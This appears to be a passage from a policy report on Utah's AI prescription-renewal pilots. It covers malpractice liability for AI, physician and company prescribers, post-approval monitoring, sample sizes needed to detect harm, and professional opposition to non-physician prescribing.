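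Courts have said very little about prescribing psychologists. A patient's lawyer could argue for a psychiatrist's standard of care, because anyone who takes on another profession's work must do it equally well. The psychologist could answer, as in Fein, that the legislature has made prescribing part of a psychologist's work. That answer seems stronger, though the two standards would often lead to the same result. For example, either kind of prescriber should ask about past mania before starting an antidepressant.

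In Utah, prescribers owe reasonable care to people other than the patient when they prescribe a drug that could lead the patient to injure someone. The state's Supreme Court ruled this in Jeffs v. West (2012). A man had killed his wife after a nurse practitioner prescribed him several drugs, including paroxetine, doxepin, Valium and a stimulant, and the couple's children sued the nurse, her consulting physician and the clinic. The court did not decide whether the nurse had been careless. Paroxetine and doxepin are both on Doctronic's formulary.

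### When a supervisor or employer also pays

An employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A clinic that employs a nurse practitioner therefore pays for the nurse's mistakes, usually through its insurer.

If a physician signs a collaborative agreement but does not employ the nurse, the patient generally has to show that the physician was careless too, for example by giving bad advice or ignoring signs that the nurse was incompetent. Illinois puts this into statute for nurse practitioners and prescribing psychologists. A physician there is not liable just for signing the agreement, unless they had reason to believe that the other clinician lacked the competence for the work, or that clinician's misconduct was deliberate or reckless.

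Responsibility has gradually moved towards the clinician who makes the decision. For 90 years, North Carolina courts protected nurses who followed a physician's orders. The state's Supreme Court ended that protection in 2022, in a case about a nurse anaesthetist and a three-year-old who suffered brain damage.

### What the claims record shows

Brock, Nicholson and Hooker (2017) counted the malpractice payments reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register, from 2005 to 2014. Each year there were 11 to 19 payments per 1,000 physicians, but only 1.1 to 1.4 per 1,000 nurse practitioners. Nurse practitioners see less complicated cases on average and perform little surgery. Lawyers may also prefer to sue the physician or the clinic, which can usually pay more.

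Benjamin McMichael, a law professor, and two colleagues reported in 2018 that malpractice payments by physicians fell by as much as 31 per cent when states gave nurse practitioners more independence. This is probably because patients have less reason to sue a physician who no longer supervises the nurse. But a fall that large is surprising, because most claims against physicians don't involve nurse practitioners, so other changes in those states may have contributed.

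Prescribing psychologists are too few for a similar study. At the nurse practitioners' claim rate, all 226 together would have about one payment every three years.

Legal claims are a poor measure of harm. Studdert and colleagues found that 97 per cent of hospital patients injured by negligence in Utah and Colorado in 1992 did not sue. A low number of claims against nurses, psychologists or AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that their prescribing is safe.

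### An AI renewal that goes wrong

The 34-year-old woman described earlier was taking sertraline, sleeping four hours a night and feeling better than she had in years. Suppose an AI system working without prior review renews her prescription for 90 days. Three weeks later she is manic, spends her savings and crashes her car.

The company probably owed her a duty of care, because its system interviewed her and sent the order to her pharmacy. Doctronic's terms of service denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. But her lawyer would certainly quote the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which reviewed those terms in May 2026 and wrote that the company was "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure."

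The standard of care is harder to establish because no profession of AI prescribers exists for comparison. Her side could cite the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which wrote that every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. The company could reply that clinicians often renew prescriptions with little review, as the office has pointed out. Doctronic says its malpractice policy ensures that the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). A court would still decide the standard, although the policy can determine who pays.

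Whether the company breached its duty depends on what she told the system. If she mentioned the change in her sleep and the system was Legion's, the company would have broken its own agreement, under which hypomania is a reason to stop. If she said she was sleeping well, the company may have done nothing wrong, unless its system failed to ask an obvious follow-up question. A full log should make this question much faster to settle than a clinician's brief notes would.

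Causation may be the hardest step, because people with bipolar disorder also become manic without antidepressants. Suppose experts agreed on these invented figures for patients like her:

| What happens to the prescription | Chance of mania within three months |
|---|---|
| The AI system renews sertraline | 45% |
| She stops sertraline and gets no other treatment | 30% |
| A clinician stops sertraline and starts a mood stabiliser | 15% |

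The patient loses if she argues that sertraline caused her mania. Of every 45 patients who became manic after a renewal, 30 would have become manic without the drug, so it made the difference for only a third. She has a stronger argument that the system should have escalated her case, because proper care would have prevented 30 of the 45 cases, and two thirds is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard.

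Her losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit. Utah caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases at $450,000, except when the patient dies, but does not cap lost income or medical bills. Malpractice cases cost too much to bring over small harms, so a patient who spends four miserable days without venlafaxine because the system wrongly refused a renewal has no realistic claim. The errors an AI system makes most often may therefore never reach a court.

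### Whom the patient could sue

The physician named on the prescription is the obvious person to hold liable. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that the doctor who signs is normally responsible for any problems the patient has. During the stages when a physician reviews and approves each case, the patient would bring an ordinary malpractice claim. In later stages, the physician may never have heard of the patient. The patient could still argue that the physician approved a bad protocol or ignored reports of similar errors, which resembles a claim against a careless supervisor.

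The company has the most control, since it chose the model, the questions and the threshold for escalation. It is liable for the negligence of its employees, but an AI system is not an employee, so the patient would probably have to show that people at the company were careless in designing, testing or monitoring it. Doctronic's physicians work through a separate group, so there could also be a dispute over who employs them. The company's description of the service may matter too. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* call it "AI-assisted, physician-authorized", while Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal."

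The developer of the underlying language model is harder to hold liable. US law generally doesn't hold the maker of a component liable for a finished product unless the component was defective or its maker took a substantial part in the product's design. A renewal company's failure to add a question about sleep probably doesn't make the general-purpose model it used defective. The patient would have a stronger case if the developer had marketed the model for prescribing or had known about a dangerous fault and not disclosed it.

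Pharmacists have fairly strong protection from liability. In 2003 Utah's Supreme Court ruled that a pharmacist who fills a prescription correctly does not have to warn about the drug's general risks, because the prescribing physician knows the patient and can better warn them. Five years later the court allowed a claim against a pharmacy that had supplied a drug after it was withdrawn from the market. That reasoning for protecting pharmacists is much weaker when no physician has considered the patient. A pharmacist who can see both paroxetine and tamoxifen on the screen, and knows that an AI system sent the renewal, may be the only person who could have caught the error.

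A Utah jury would divide the fault among these parties, and each would pay only its own share. If the jury assigned 70 per cent of the fault to a start-up that had run out of money and 30 per cent to the physician, the patient would collect 30 per cent of the damages.

### Negligence or a defective product?

Malpractice is a form of negligence, so the patient has to prove carelessness. Product liability depends on whether a product was defective when sold, and in principle the maker can be liable even if it took all reasonable care. US courts recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing errors, unsafe design, and inadequate warnings.

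A claim over a badly designed product differs less from a negligence claim than it might seem, because in many states the patient has to show that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. That should be fairly easy to show with software, since adding a question about sleep, or a fixed rule against renewing paroxetine for a patient taking tamoxifen, would cost almost nothing. The company's log and old test results could show whether anyone had considered such changes.

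It is unclear whether software counts as a product. Courts have usually treated medical care as a service and information as something other than a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to go ahead after a 14-year-old's suicide. The parties settled before an appeals court could review that ruling.

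Few cases have dealt with harm from medical software. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed about 800 lawsuits involving software and reported in 2024 that only 51 concerned physical injury. It is unclear whether the company behind a prescribing system is responsible as a doctor would be. Mello told Marketplace that "the courts have not worked that out", mostly because nobody has asked them to. Settlements also limit precedent, because they seldom produce a published ruling.

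Federal law could also affect these cases. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, Gerke and two co-authors ask whether AI prescribing breaches federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. If it does, a patient might use the breach as evidence of negligence, regardless of what Utah has waived. The lack of FDA review also leaves the company more exposed to lawsuits, because full FDA approval protects medical device makers from most state lawsuits.

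The European Union has settled part of this question by legislation. Its revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product was defective in some cases that are too technical for the injured person to prove.

### Utah's answer

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies on ordinary liability law and adds three requirements. Every prescription must be issued under the licence and national identifier of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. Before enrolling patients, a company must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, or insure itself. Patients keep their usual legal remedies, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms.

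The ban on disclaimers addresses terms like Doctronic's, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a patient paying $4 every three months could recover at most $200. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello raised the disclaimers as an open question about accountability. Two months later, the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. Courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but a patient who reads one may never call a lawyer. Doctronic has since rewritten its terms to list Utah renewals as a separate service, and it says that different terms apply to each service.

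The insurance requirement is less secure. The office's October 2025 contract with Doctronic requires adequate financial resources but does not mention insurance, and the office's FAQ gives no minimum amount of coverage. Doctronic says it has a policy, and the law firm Sheppard Mullin suggests in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* that this coverage may influence how courts assign responsibility. Self-insurance by a start-up gives patients little protection, because the money disappears if the company fails. The state will not pay, since Doctronic agreed to cover any claims against the office and the licensing division arising from the pilot.

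Utah's prescriber-of-record rule also conflicts with the Doctronic agreement. The FAQ tells patients that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched," but the licensing division has promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. The patient can still sue that physician, though malpractice insurance usually pays the award. Physicians cannot insure against losing a licence, so the waiver removes the penalty they probably fear most.

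The waiver excludes physicians who have contact with the patient, so a physician who noticed something odd and phoned the patient would lose this protection, while one who never checked on the patient's treatment would keep it. The state could fix this by protecting physicians who intervene in good faith and disciplining those who ignore warnings about the system.

### What clinicians think

In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues published a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Only seven worked in psychiatry, and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so the results may not represent clinicians nationally.

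Few of them wanted AI systems to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5 per cent, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex medical problems. It fell to 14 per cent for patients with complex problems. For high-risk renewals and all new prescriptions, support was 5 per cent or less, and more than 83 per cent were opposed.

The survey also asked about a system that stops and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. Of those who answered, 67.4 per cent said they would not permit AI prescribing without this feature. This does not mean they would permit it with the feature, since support for autonomous prescribing was low. They thought the feature helped only if the system's confidence matched how often it was right, and 5.3 per cent wanted the AI company to set the threshold.

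The respondents then considered four cases in which an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. The system acted alone in two cases. In the other two, it escalated to a clinician, who agreed with it and recorded why. Within each pair, the system was confident in one case and unsure in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

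In all four cases, they assigned more responsibility on average to the three organisations than to the two individuals. The gap was smallest when the system was unsure and a clinician had approved its choice. When the system acted alone, they blamed the AI company more if the system had been confident than if it had been unsure.

The averages understate how much respondents blamed clinicians, because the average for individuals includes the patient, whom respondents blamed least in every case. When the system escalated, clinicians may have received at least as much blame as the organisations. All the respondents also have a stake in who is held liable, and their written comments showed it. Their main worry was that liability would fall on clinicians by default, and one wrote that "if providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." None of the four cases involved a renewal.

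### Four ways to pay

Courts and insurers already know how to handle claims against the named physician, but making that physician pay works badly at the scale of software. Suppose one physician's name is on 100,000 renewals a year and one in 10,000 leads to a malpractice payment. That physician would have ten payments a year, while the average American physician has one every 50 to 90 years. No insurer would treat this as an ordinary medical practice. The physician also cannot change the model or the threshold, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent errors. Physicians should be liable for the cases they review and the protocols they write, because they control those.

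Strict liability would make the company pay for every injury its system caused, whether or not anyone was careless. Patients would no longer need to prove what a reasonable AI company should have done, and the price of a renewal would reflect the cost of injuries. If one renewal in 100,000 caused an injury worth $400,000, covering it would add $4 to each renewal, doubling Doctronic's price. But clinicians pay only for negligent harm, so a system safer than the average clinic could end up costing more because it had to cover injuries that clinicians' patients bear themselves. Patients would also still have to prove causation, which is often the hardest part in psychiatry.

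A compensation fund would pay injured patients without a lawsuit. The closest American model is the federal vaccine injury programme, which collects 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. At 75 cents each, 100,000 renewals a year would raise $75,000, too little to compensate one serious injury. The vaccine programme also presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. A similar list would be hard to write for antidepressants, because suicidal thoughts and mania are also symptoms of the illnesses that lead people to take them. A fund makes more sense once AI systems handle millions of renewals, and each company's contribution should then depend on its safety record.

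That leaves liability for the company, under ordinary negligence law, as the best choice for the pilots. The company can prevent the most errors, spread the cost over all its renewals and buy insurance, and no new law is needed. The main weakness of this approach is that patients may struggle to prove what went wrong in a complicated system. A court could reduce that problem by presuming that the company breached its duty of care when the system did not follow one of its stopping rules or the company could not produce the log. LaRocco and colleagues suggest a useful refinement, in which the clinician who made the final choice would bear more of the responsibility when a case is uncertain because the medical evidence is divided, and the developer would bear more when the system failed to stop on a case it was not competent to handle.

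Other proposals, including a draft model act that limits damages, would reduce what companies owe. Utah could instead make its present rules more dependable by requiring a minimum amount of insurance that continues after the pilot ends. Patients there generally have two years after discovering an injury to bring a malpractice claim, but no more than four years after the treatment, while a pilot lasts twelve months before any extension. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a company that closed its pilot and let its policy lapse could leave its last patients' claims uninsured for years.

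## Monitoring after authority is granted

Few patients harmed by a prescriber sue, and lawsuits often take years. States also monitor prescribers after licensing them, but they mostly rely on someone noticing and reporting a problem. That is a weak safeguard for software, which can renew thousands of prescriptions for patients who never learn that one was unsafe.

### How states watch licensed prescribers

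A licence lasts a year or two in most states. To renew it, a prescriber pays a fee, declares any convictions or discipline elsewhere, and completes continuing education (40 hours every two years for a physician in Utah). Nobody reads patients' charts before renewal, so a psychiatrist who has stopped ordering blood tests for patients on lithium can still renew.

Between renewals, boards rely mainly on complaints. A patient, relative or colleague writes to the board, whose staff may then ask for records and interview the people involved. If the board finds the complaint justified, it can issue a warning, limit what the prescriber may do, or suspend or revoke the licence.

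The National Practitioner Data Bank helps stop disciplined prescribers from starting again elsewhere. Since 1990, boards and hospitals have had to report certain actions against practitioners to it, and insurers have had to report malpractice payments. Hospitals must check it when they appoint a clinician and at least every two years afterwards. Boards can choose whether to check it, and the public cannot look up a named clinician.

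The Data Bank would be much less useful for monitoring software. If an insurer settles a claim against a company and the claim names no clinician, the insurer has nothing to report. A second state considering the same AI system would then find no record of the case there.

States watch controlled substances much more closely than other drugs. Pharmacies report each one they dispense to a state database, usually within a day, and prescribers can look up a patient there before writing another prescription. Officials can find out who prescribed a patient's alprazolam, which is controlled, but have no comparable record for sertraline, which is not. Buchmueller and Carey found in 2018 that fewer Medicare patients collected opioids from five or more doctors in states that required prescribers to check the database, while databases that prescribers could ignore had no clear effect. Utah's AI pilots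 exclude controlled substances, so these databases don't cover the pilots' prescriptions.

Hospitals also review their own clinicians through committees of colleagues, who examine deaths, complications and complaints, usually in confidence. A hospital must tell the Data Bank if it restricts a physician's work there for more than 30 days, but the consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2009 that nearly half of hospitals had never filed such a report. Many psychiatric prescribers work only in clinics or by video, so no hospital reviews them.

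### How often boards act

State medical boards seriously discipline very few physicians, and the rate varies widely by state. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by Oshel and Steinbrook, counts actions that clearly affected a physician's ability to practise, such as suspensions and revocations. Boards took 0.81 of these a year per 1,000 licensed physicians. The rate was 1.82 in Ohio and 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana.

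Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are eleven times worse, so they attribute the gap to the boards. This seems right for a gap that large, although smaller ones could reflect how many licence holders practise in a state. Serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board, which has almost 56,000 licensees, fell from 30 in 2021 to 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, too quickly to be explained by improvement among its doctors.

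Public Citizen says medical boards discipline too few physicians because they lack money and staff, and because they react to complaints instead of starting investigations (Connecticut Public, 2021). Oshel, a former Data Bank official, also blames physicians' dominance of the boards, according to The Hospitalist. Nobody knows what the right rate of discipline would be. Oshel and Steinbrook acknowledge that even the highest rate they have recorded, 2.29 per 1,000 physicians in Kentucky, may be too low to protect patients.

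A psychiatric case shows how slow regulators can be to act. In 2009 ProPublica and the Chicago Tribune used prescription counts that the state already held to report that Michael Reinstein, a Chicago psychiatrist, had prescribed more clozapine to Illinois Medicaid patients in one year than all the Medicaid doctors in Texas, Florida and North Carolina combined. Illinois suspended his licence in 2014, and he later pleaded guilty to taking kickbacks from a maker of the drug.

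Discipline is also a poor measure of ordinary quality of care. Federal investigators estimated that Medicare patients suffered about 59,000 preventable injuries a month in hospital in 2008, while boards now take about 100 serious actions a month against physicians of every kind. Most of those injuries presumably came from errors that don't justify taking away a licence. To learn how patients are doing under a group of prescribers, a regulator therefore has to collect outcome data directly.

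No state appears to have kept a registry of prescribing psychologists that records who wrote each prescription. A registry would have been cheap, since there were only 226 prescribing psychologists in 2024. Without one, Hughes and colleagues had to infer the prescriber from insurance bills, and the argument over safety has continued for more than twenty years.

### What Utah's pilots must report

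Utah requires more of AI companies than any state requires of an individual prescriber. Its requirements are stricter for pilot programs that start treatment than for those that renew prescriptions.

| | Renewal pilots | Pilots that start treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Monthly | Monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports |
| Main contents | Renewals accepted and denied, agreement rates, complaints, adverse outcomes | Agreement rates, hard stops, escalation rates, complaints |
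| After a severe adverse event | No separate deadline in Doctronic's agreement or the state's summary of Legion's | Report within 24 hours, and physicians review every case again |

Doctronic must also report trends that its physicians notice and, within 30 days of the pilot's end, any legal action or harm to users. If the state did not extend the pilot, that final report was due in late November 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies the key figures itself. State law requires the office to audit companies during their agreements and, according to the Utah Legislature, to report its findings to a legislative committee before 30 November each year.

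The monthly reports have serious gaps because Doctronic has to report an adverse outcome only if it "becomes aware" of one, and it has no duty to look. A woman who becomes manic after a renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where nobody has a reason to tell Doctronic. The company may see only that she did not come back for her next renewal.

The state has also put off most measures of benefit and health. When the pilot started, Utah said it would publish figures on adherence (whether patients keep taking their drugs), timeliness, satisfaction, safety, workflow and spending, according to BABL AI's *Utah Launches First State-Backed Pilot Allowing Autonomous AI to Renew Prescriptions*. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had agreed with Doctronic to start with core safety measures and add wider outcomes later, including results for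 particular groups of patients. Starting small is reasonable while physicians approve every renewal, but the state is losing a baseline it will want, because it can't later survey the first patients as they were before they used the system.

Monitoring also requires people to read the reports. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that five AI specialists, none of them a physician, oversaw the refill pilot in July 2026. Utah has invited its medical board to review agreement and escalation figures, and volunteer clinicians are now checking Doctronic's data. The workload could grow quickly, because the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

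Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours about a severe reaction to an acne cream, but a suicide attempt after an AI-renewed antidepressant could apparently wait for the next monthly report. Utah should apply the 24-hour deadline to the psychiatric pilot too.

The automatic return to physician review would be harder to copy in psychiatry. Severe reactions to acne creams are rare, so a single one is a good reason to stop. People with depression sometimes end up in hospital even when their clinicians prescribe well. If 2 per cent of 10,000 patients had a psychiatric emergency in a year, the company would report about four a week, and the system would never leave full review. A workable rule would have an independent clinician examine each event within a few days and restore full review if the renewal plausibly contributed. Full review would also return if events became much more frequent than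 is usual for similar patients.

### What software makes possible, and necessary

An independent clinician investigating such an event would need the system's log. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) propose that every AI recommendation carry a time stamp and a link to the patient information available at that moment, and that the record separate what the system recommended from what a professional finally authorised. They work in a hospital pharmacy and oppose autonomous prescribing altogether, but their proposal would be useful in Utah, where a reviewer's correction could otherwise hide the system's mistake.

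Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets no minimum time for the company to keep its log, and the company says it stores only the patient data needed for continuity of care and quality assurance. Patients in Utah may have up to four years to bring a malpractice claim, so the state should require companies to keep logs at least that long.

A log is hard to interpret unless it identifies the software version. For an AI prescriber, the version includes the language model, its instructions, the fixed rules, the escalation threshold and the drug database. The company should keep a frozen copy of each version so that an investigator can test it on the same case or a slightly different one.

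Rerunning the model to review a past prescribing decision may not always be possible, because a company that rents its language model from a larger developer loses access when the developer retires the model. A language model's answers also vary, so one new run does not prove what happened the first time. The log therefore has to contain the actual conversation and outputs.

Retesting matters as much as the record. The FDA has a method for retesting devices that change, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In the plan, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs review.

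These plans apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device, and no one has disclosed an FDA review of Utah's systems. Utah could still write similar plans into its agreements. For example, a plan for a renewal system might let the company add a dangerous drug combination to the list of automatic stops after running a standard set of test cases. Replacing the language model or loosening the escalation threshold would fall outside the plan and bring back full physician review.

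Doctronic's agreement has no such clause. In its proposal, the company promises to update its clinical guidelines and safety settings regularly, and says it will use patients' outcomes in training the AI. A change to the agreed workflow would need the office's written approval, but a new model that followed the same workflow might not, even though it could make different decisions.

Some researchers want medical AI to learn continuously from its own work. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to build such systems for medical imaging and call them an aspiration for now. If an AI prescriber changed after every patient, a state would have no fixed version to approve, so agreements should prohibit changes unless the company releases them as tested versions.

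Performance can also fall when the software stays the same, because the mix of patients changes. Engineers call this drift, and the state's slides for the medical board list it among the things long-term oversight should assess.

Checking results separately for each patient group is the best way to detect both drift and faults that affect only some patients. Suppose 5 per cent of patients use the system in Spanish and the rest use English, and physicians agree with it in only 80 per cent of the Spanish cases but in all the English ones. Overall agreement would be 99 per cent, and the system would pass Legion's first stage about nine times in ten. Utah's office has mentioned help in several languages as a possible benefit, so it has good reason to check results by language.

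Reviewers need to check a larger share of cases from small groups, though. A group that accounts for 5 per cent of renewals would contribute only about 62 of 1,250 reviewed cases. If reviewers found no errors in those 62, the group's true error rate could still be almost 5 per cent. The state could have physicians review a larger share of cases from small groups, and for longer, while sampling the rest at 5 to 10 per cent.

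### How many patients it takes to see a harm

Finding out whether patients do worse needs a comparison of outcomes, with far more patients than the pilots' review stages include.

Suppose that 2 per cent of stable patients on antidepressants normally have a psychiatric emergency visit in a year, and that poor renewals would raise this to 3 per cent. These rates are only for illustration. The state wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of patients needed in each group is:

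n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The second bracket reflects how much the two rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. This gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 patients who use the AI system and another 3,800 whose clinicians renew their prescriptions.

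| Patients in each group | Emergency visits at 2% | Emergency visits at 3% | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 7 or 8 | About 10% |
| 1,250 | 25 | 37 or 38 | 36% |
| 3,800 | 76 | 114 | 80% |

The pilots are further from this than the table suggests, because they count renewals rather than patients. A patient who renews every 90 days has four renewals a year, so 1,250 renewals could come from little more than 300 people. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months across all drugs. At that pace it would need nearly five years to reach 3,800 renewals, even if each were for a different patient on an antidepressant. Utah's rules limit a pilot to three years.

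Larger increases in harm could be detected sooner. If emergency visits doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, about 1,100 patients in each group would be enough to detect the change. Rarer harms would take far longer to detect. Detecting a rise in hospital-treated self-harm from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent would need about 15,600 patients in each group.

Two changes would make the task more manageable. The state could draw more comparison patients from insurers' existing records. With ten for every patient in the AI group, that group could shrink from 3,800 to about 2,400. The state could also require every renewal company to measure the same outcomes in the same way, and then combine their figures. The combined figures could hide a fault in one company's system if the other two worked well, so the state would still need to check each company separately for larger harms.

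### Which outcomes to count, and who should hold the data

For psychiatric renewals, four outcomes would cover most of what can go wrong.

- Relapse, which the company can measure with a depression questionnaire at each renewal, plus questions about mania.
- Psychiatric emergency visits and hospital stays, which appear in hospital and insurance records.
- Self-harm, from the same records and from death certificates.
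- Gaps in treatment, which pharmacy records show fairly well.

In the ANTLER trial, relapse was common even among patients who stayed on their antidepressant, so a company's relapse rate means little without a comparison group. Follow-up must also include patients who stop using the service, because those who relapse may be the least likely to return.

Monitoring has to include patients whom the system turned away. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a review of AI for treating addiction, points out that less prescribing can look safe in crude figures when patients are actually missing treatment they need. A renewal system that refused every difficult case would have an excellent safety record among the patients it approved. The patients it refused might have run out of venlafaxine and relapsed, but the monthly reports would list them only as denied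 requests.

The company should not be the only holder of these data, because it has a financial interest in the result and has data only on patients who come back. The AI office cannot do the monitoring alone either. It does not want companies to send it identifiable patient records, and without identifying details it cannot match a renewal to a hospital visit.

Utah's health department is better placed because it already collects insurance claims and records of emergency visits for the whole state. Companies could send it a list of everyone who requested a renewal, with the date, drug, decision and software version. The department could match the list to its own records, select similar patients whose clinicians renewed the same drugs for comparison, and pass the data without names to university researchers, who would publish results for each system. Companies would have to tell patients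 about this before they enrol, and the agreements already require companies to explain how they will use and share patient data.

Insurance claims would miss people without insurance, and federal law lets many employers that insure their own staff withhold their data. Patients who pay cash for a cheap generic drug may leave no pharmacy claim, which would look like a gap in treatment. Claims also arrive months late, so the state would still need prompt reports from the companies. A short message to each patient a few weeks after a renewal, asking about mood, sleep and any hospital visit, would catch some problems while a clinician could still help.

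## Professional opposition and the choice of regulator

Better patient data would not settle who should be allowed to act on it. In the United States, professions have usually fought over that question in state legislatures. Physicians' groups have made much the same case against prescribing by psychologists, nurse practitioners and now software.

### What physicians predicted

The American Medical Association's first objection is that non-physician prescribers have less training than physicians. They do, but the gap is smaller than the association's headline figures suggest. Its more serious claim is that prescribers without medical training will miss physical illness. Garvey quotes Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, a Harvard psychiatrist, describing patients referred for anxiety who turn out to have a blood clot in the lung or an irregular heartbeat. Supporters say a psychologist can send such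 a patient for tests, but Brendel answers that this happens only if the prescriber knows what to look for.

The other objection is about fairness. If states respond to shortages by licensing people with less training, patients in poor and rural areas may get second-rate care while everyone else keeps their doctors. As Brendel puts it, "Giving people access to unsafe care is not giving people access to care." The association would rather pay for telehealth permanently, have psychiatrists advise family practices and train more psychiatrists. Training more psychiatrists is slow. Of 200 residency places added nationwide in 2025, about 140 were for primary care and psychiatry combined.

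Gallios, the psychologist who campaigns for prescribing authority, replies that opponents offer anecdotes instead of data, and accuses medical associations of protecting their members' position at patients' expense. Opponents have produced no data showing extra harm, but the insurance studies that supporters cite counted drug reactions and psychiatric emergencies, not blood clots mistaken for anxiety.

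Gallios also argues that few psychologists prescribe because physicians have blocked laws that would allow it. That opposition explains why most states have no prescribing psychologists, but not why so few psychologists prescribe in the states that allow it.

### The competition argument

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, supported the charge of self-interest in a 2014 policy paper, *Competition and the Regulation of Advanced Practice Nurses*. They argued that mandatory physician supervision lets one profession control whether a competitor can work. A nurse practitioner who can't find a willing physician or afford the fee can't practise independently or at all. The staff urged legislators to keep such a rule only if it addresses a real safety problem that a less restrictive rule would not solve.

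A year later, the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that a board run by members of the profession it regulates can face competition claims unless state officials actively supervise it. A medical board that turned down AI companies could face the same kind of claim.

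When FTC staff argued that nurse practitioners did not need supervision, they could point to decades of nurse practitioners' work. AI prescribers have no comparable record, so the argument against restricting competitors is much weaker for them, but it still gives regulators a reason to ask physicians for evidence as well as opinions.

### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | Made by | What happened |
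|---|---|---|
| Patients would come to harm | Physicians' groups | No large rise in recorded harm, but the studies of psychologists could have missed rare harms |
| Psychologists would miss physical illness | Physicians' groups | The insurance studies did not measure this |
| Access would not improve | Physicians' groups | Largely right about psychologists, wrong about nurse practitioners |
| Poorer and rural patients would get worse care | Physicians' groups | Nurses treated more of these patients, but there is little evidence on the quality of their psychiatric care |
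| 10 to 14 per cent of psychologists would train to prescribe | Supporters | Fewer than 2 per cent gained the authority in states that allow it |
| Psychologists would take more patients off drugs | Supporters | No clear difference from psychiatrists |
| Suicides would fall | Supporters | The estimates are too large to be believable |

Neither side's claims have been reliable. Physicians' groups were right that letting psychologists prescribe would do little for access, but the harm they warned of has not appeared. Supporters still make large claims. Gallios estimates that such laws might have saved 43,000 to 61,000 lives since 1999 in the states without them, but this figure depends entirely on the doubtful estimate that the laws reduce suicides by 5 to 7 per cent.

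Legislators have seldom decided these votes on the evidence. In 2025, bills to let psychologists prescribe failed in nine states, and Virginia's legislature ordered a study instead. Vermont passed such a law the next year, though little new evidence on safety had appeared.

### The same contest over AI

The American Medical Association objected to Utah's first pilot as soon as it became public. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported criticism from the association's chief executive, John Whyte, and supporters' argument that AI would save rural patients time and money.

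The American Psychiatric Association has long opposed prescribing by psychologists, but it takes a milder line on AI. It says AI should support clinicians' judgement and not replace it, but it also expects AI prescribing to stay and sees a role for carefully designed pilots. It wants independent clinical testing before wide use, regular checks for bias, clear rules on liability and continuous monitoring. It asks for human oversight of "higher-risk prescribing decisions", which, read literally, would let software renew low-risk drugs alone.

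The association may find software less threatening because physicians can expect to supervise it, whereas independent psychologists compete with them. It still raises valid concerns about patients who have bipolar disorder with mixed symptoms, use drugs or alcohol, or take several medicines. It says that judging these patients' progress takes a clinician who has known them for some time.

Some opponents have no income at stake. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the Utah medical board's call for suspension. In July it joined ten other organisations in asking the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license physicians, to press state boards to oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety (Public Citizen, 2026). Federation representatives had told Utah's board in June that the federation's guidance treats AI as a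 tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover AI working autonomously.

### Utah's medical board and the AI office

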